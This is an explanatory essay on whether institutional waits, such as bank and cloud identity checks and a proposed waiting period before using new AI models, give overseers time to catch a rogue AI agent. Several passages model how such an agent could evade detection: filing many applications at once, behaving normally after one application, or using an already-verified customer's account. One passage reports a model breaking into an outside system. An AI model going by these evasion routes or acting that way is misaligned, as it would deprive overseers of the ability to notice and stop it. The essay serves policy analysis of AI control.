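The overseers need time both to notice a problem and to act on it. Suppose they read the agent's logs once a week and need a day to act on what they find. If an approval takes two days, they will be in time only if they read the logs within a day of the application, a one in seven (14%) chance. Doubling the approval time to four days raises the chance to 43%. Reading the logs every day would raise it to 100%, even with a two-day approval.

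Overseers can take far longer than a week to notice a problem. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January. If a problem can stay hidden for months, even a 23-day wait for a bank to open an account doesn't give overseers enough time to notice it.

Unlike a delay, a refusal can stop a bad request without any action from overseers. A bank that spots a forged passport can turn the application down while the agent's operator is asleep. Software that rejects forgeries in two seconds may stop many bad applications, while a month-long queue that ends in automatic approval stops none by itself. An institution can therefore speed up a check without making it less likely to catch a bad request, though overseers lose whatever time the delay gave them.

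### Why an agent might not mind waiting

The case for relying on waits is that even a more capable agent can't shorten a bank's queue, and the bank's decision doesn't depend on whether the AI company trained its model well. Applications also leave records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that a cloud provider's records can link computing power to real people and help investigators after an incident. These safeguards protect people only if the agent has no faster route.

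One objection is that waiting does little harm to an agent. It doesn't get impatient, and it uses almost no computing power while idle. But it may lose its access before the answer comes. If overseers have a 5% chance each day of discovering and stopping it, it has only a 31% chance of lasting through a 23-day wait. If the daily chance is 1%, that rises to 79%. An agent that files one application and then behaves normally may also give its overseers very little to discover.

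An agent can also have many applications pending at once. Suppose each institution has a 10% chance of accepting a bad application and a 5% chance of reporting it to the agent's operator. If the institutions decide independently, an agent that applies to ten of them has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance and a 40% chance of at least one report. Each additional application raises both chances. If the institutions warned one another, a single report could stop all ten applications.

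### Slow people also respond slowly

The slow replies and approvals that delay an agent can also delay the people trying to stop it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. At a company, an engineer might need a manager's approval to suspend an agent and a lawyer's approval to contact the bank, and both waits add to the time overseers need to respond.

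However, an organisation can speed up its response without speeding up its approvals. Suppose that 23 of the overseers' 24 hours are spent waiting for permission to suspend the agent. If the organisation gives the engineer on duty standing authority to suspend it, the response takes one hour. The overseers then have an hour to spare even on the 2-hour route. A mistaken suspension usually loses some work, so an organisation can allow suspensions with less scrutiny than large payments. Standing authority is harder to give for agents that run essential services, because stopping them suddenly could do damage.

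### Careless approval

The more requests agents send, the less time people have for each one. A manager who has six hours a day for approvals can spend 18 minutes on each of 20 requests, but less than two minutes on each of 200. The requests may still wait just as long, even though the manager is less likely to refuse the ones that should be refused.

Studies of coding agents show some signs of this. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. In the study by Yu and colleagues that Agarwal's team cites, individual reviewers approved more of agents' code over time and commented less on it.

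The studies show that the number of approvals is a poor measure of how much checking people do, but neither result proves that people became careless. The agents may have improved, and the experienced users may have been watching for trouble instead of approving each action. That could be safer if they had been giving most of their approvals without much thought.

Institutions can be careless as well. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, write that US law required banks to report certain transactions, but from 1972 to 1985 regulators didn't enforce the requirement and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply even though the rule hadn't changed.

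One remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals. If 180 of the manager's 200 requests are routine and can be approved automatically within a spending limit, the manager again has 18 minutes for each of the remaining 20. But a harmful request may look routine, so someone would still need to check a sample of the automatic approvals.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Egan and Heim propose using an institutional check on purpose. They want the US government to require know-your-customer (KYC) checks from companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. Under their scheme, which borrows from banking, a cloud provider might have to:

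- identify the customer's directors and the people who ultimately own it
- compare this information with government registers
- ask in general terms what the computing power is for
- watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose
- report high-risk customers to the government, and refuse those the rules exclude

Egan and Heim's scheme for computing providers was mainly meant to oversee companies and foreign militaries that might train powerful AI models. But they note that customers could also include AI agents that behave like computer worms, seeking computing power to copy themselves. They recommend that providers check that every customer covered by the scheme is a legitimate legal entity. An agent acting for itself would fail that check, whereas proposed know-your-agent (KYA) checks are meant to let authorised agents through.

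The scheme would miss most agents of this kind, because it applies only to customers who use about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million. The agent that ran up a $6,531 cloud bill in a day would have needed about 21 years to spend that much at the same rate. The scheme also focuses on computing power for training models, while an agent needs computing power for running a model if it is to keep operating or copy itself.

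A much lower threshold would catch more agents but send many ordinary customers through the checks. Egan and Heim warn that monitoring all AI models would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. Customers might also split a large project into smaller orders, as some bank customers did to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Cloud providers could detect this by comparing records, but US competition law may restrict what they can share.

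A cloud provider, unlike a seller of chips, can cut off a customer at any time, so a mistaken approval does less lasting harm if someone notices it. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could disable an AI system that spread like a computer worm. They think the billing and technical data that providers mostly already have is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model. But providers can't check finer details, such as whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data.

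These checks would be less effective against an agent that breaks into the account of a customer who has already passed them. An agent inside an AI company with its own data centres might not deal with an outside provider. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies could keep similar records of their internal use, and Heim and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't be able to avoid the rules by supplying their own computing power.

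US policy moved towards such checks and then partly away from them. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, called for providers to check foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers who used comparable amounts of computing power. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for foreign customers in January 2024, but it had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

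### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a wait that AI companies might not otherwise face. It outlines US legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait substantially longer. Amodei wants to prevent a process in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding what is happening.

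Existing delays may not keep AI research from accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

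Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait than the one Amodei recommends for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days and may extend this later. Whether either period is long enough depends on what evaluators have to do. METR had two weeks of access when it tested Claude Opus 5.5, and its study of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If similar work began on the day a company finished training a model, the evaluators would have the following time to spare:

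| Waiting period | Two-week test | Eleven-week study |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | 63 days late |
| 60 days | 46 days to spare | 17 days late |
| 90 days | 76 days to spare | 13 days to spare |

The eleven-week study examined a whole company, so a study of one model might be faster. But the table includes no time for acting on the results, such as correcting a fault in the model.

Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is an example of people using a delay, but the number doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many the company would have fixed anyway.

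Critics mostly accept the idea but consider the waits too short. Research doesn't stop during the waiting period, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 3 times as fast. The delay from holding back the new model is

delay = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

A 60-day wait would then delay progress by only 10 days. If the new model made research 10 times as fast, the same wait would delay progress by 45 days. The rule therefore delays progress most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when Amodei most wants people to have time.

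Delays also add up over several models, and two analyses estimate the total. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives median estimates for when AI could do all AI research and nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait after each model | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
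|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Both analyses rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so they are not independent. Lifland describes the estimates as highly uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal. In similar modelling, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

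Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that their estimates fall far short of that. Lifland would lengthen the waiting period and limit the computing power companies use for AI research, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States would need an agreement with China because its lead is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

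Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Anthropic's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

These criticisms mainly concern how much later powerful AI would arrive. A wait could still be useful if evaluators found a dangerous fault in that time and someone had the power to keep the model out of use. Amodei's outline would let the government block a company from training a model or using it internally if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. Anthropic's voluntary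 14-day wait does not by itself give any outsider the power to block a model.

### Will institutions set the pace?

How much protection waits offer also depends on whether people and institutions keep limiting what AI can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than the technology will. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and concern for safety.

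Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can give people valuable time to shape AI's effects, but they don't want to preserve every delay. They would ask whether drug trials could become faster and more efficient. A trial protects patients mainly by showing when a drug is harmful or useless. A faster trial that did this equally well would get good drugs to patients sooner without reducing that protection.

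They also argue that there is a growing gap between AI's ability on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers, and faster approvals would not have improved them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much faster change. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument starts from mathematics, where AI systems went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He thinks the same methods suit AI research well because it also has many clear measures of success.

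Patel's examples of such measures in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) include how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters a new video game. An agent that can test its own ideas by computer doesn't have to wait for a person to judge each one, though it may still have to wait for permission to start an expensive training run. Patel also concedes that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything, so the forecast depends on progress in AI research spreading to other kinds of work.

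Patel's prediction about expertise is largely compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' view of institutions. By 2030, an AI system could choose treatments better than any doctor, while a new drug still took years to pass its trials. The two views conflict more over AI research, where Patel expects AI companies' internal work to speed up progress. Waits at hospitals and banks would do little to slow that work, and the companies could remove many of their own approval steps.

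The dates matter because new safeguards take time to introduce. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel interviews two researchers about how likely it is that, before 2029, AI will rapidly improve itself until it is more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, whose median estimate for full automation is 2040, puts the chance at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If a law requiring a waiting period took three years to pass and enforce, it would start at the end of 2029, at least a year too late in the case Kokotajlo considers more likely than not.
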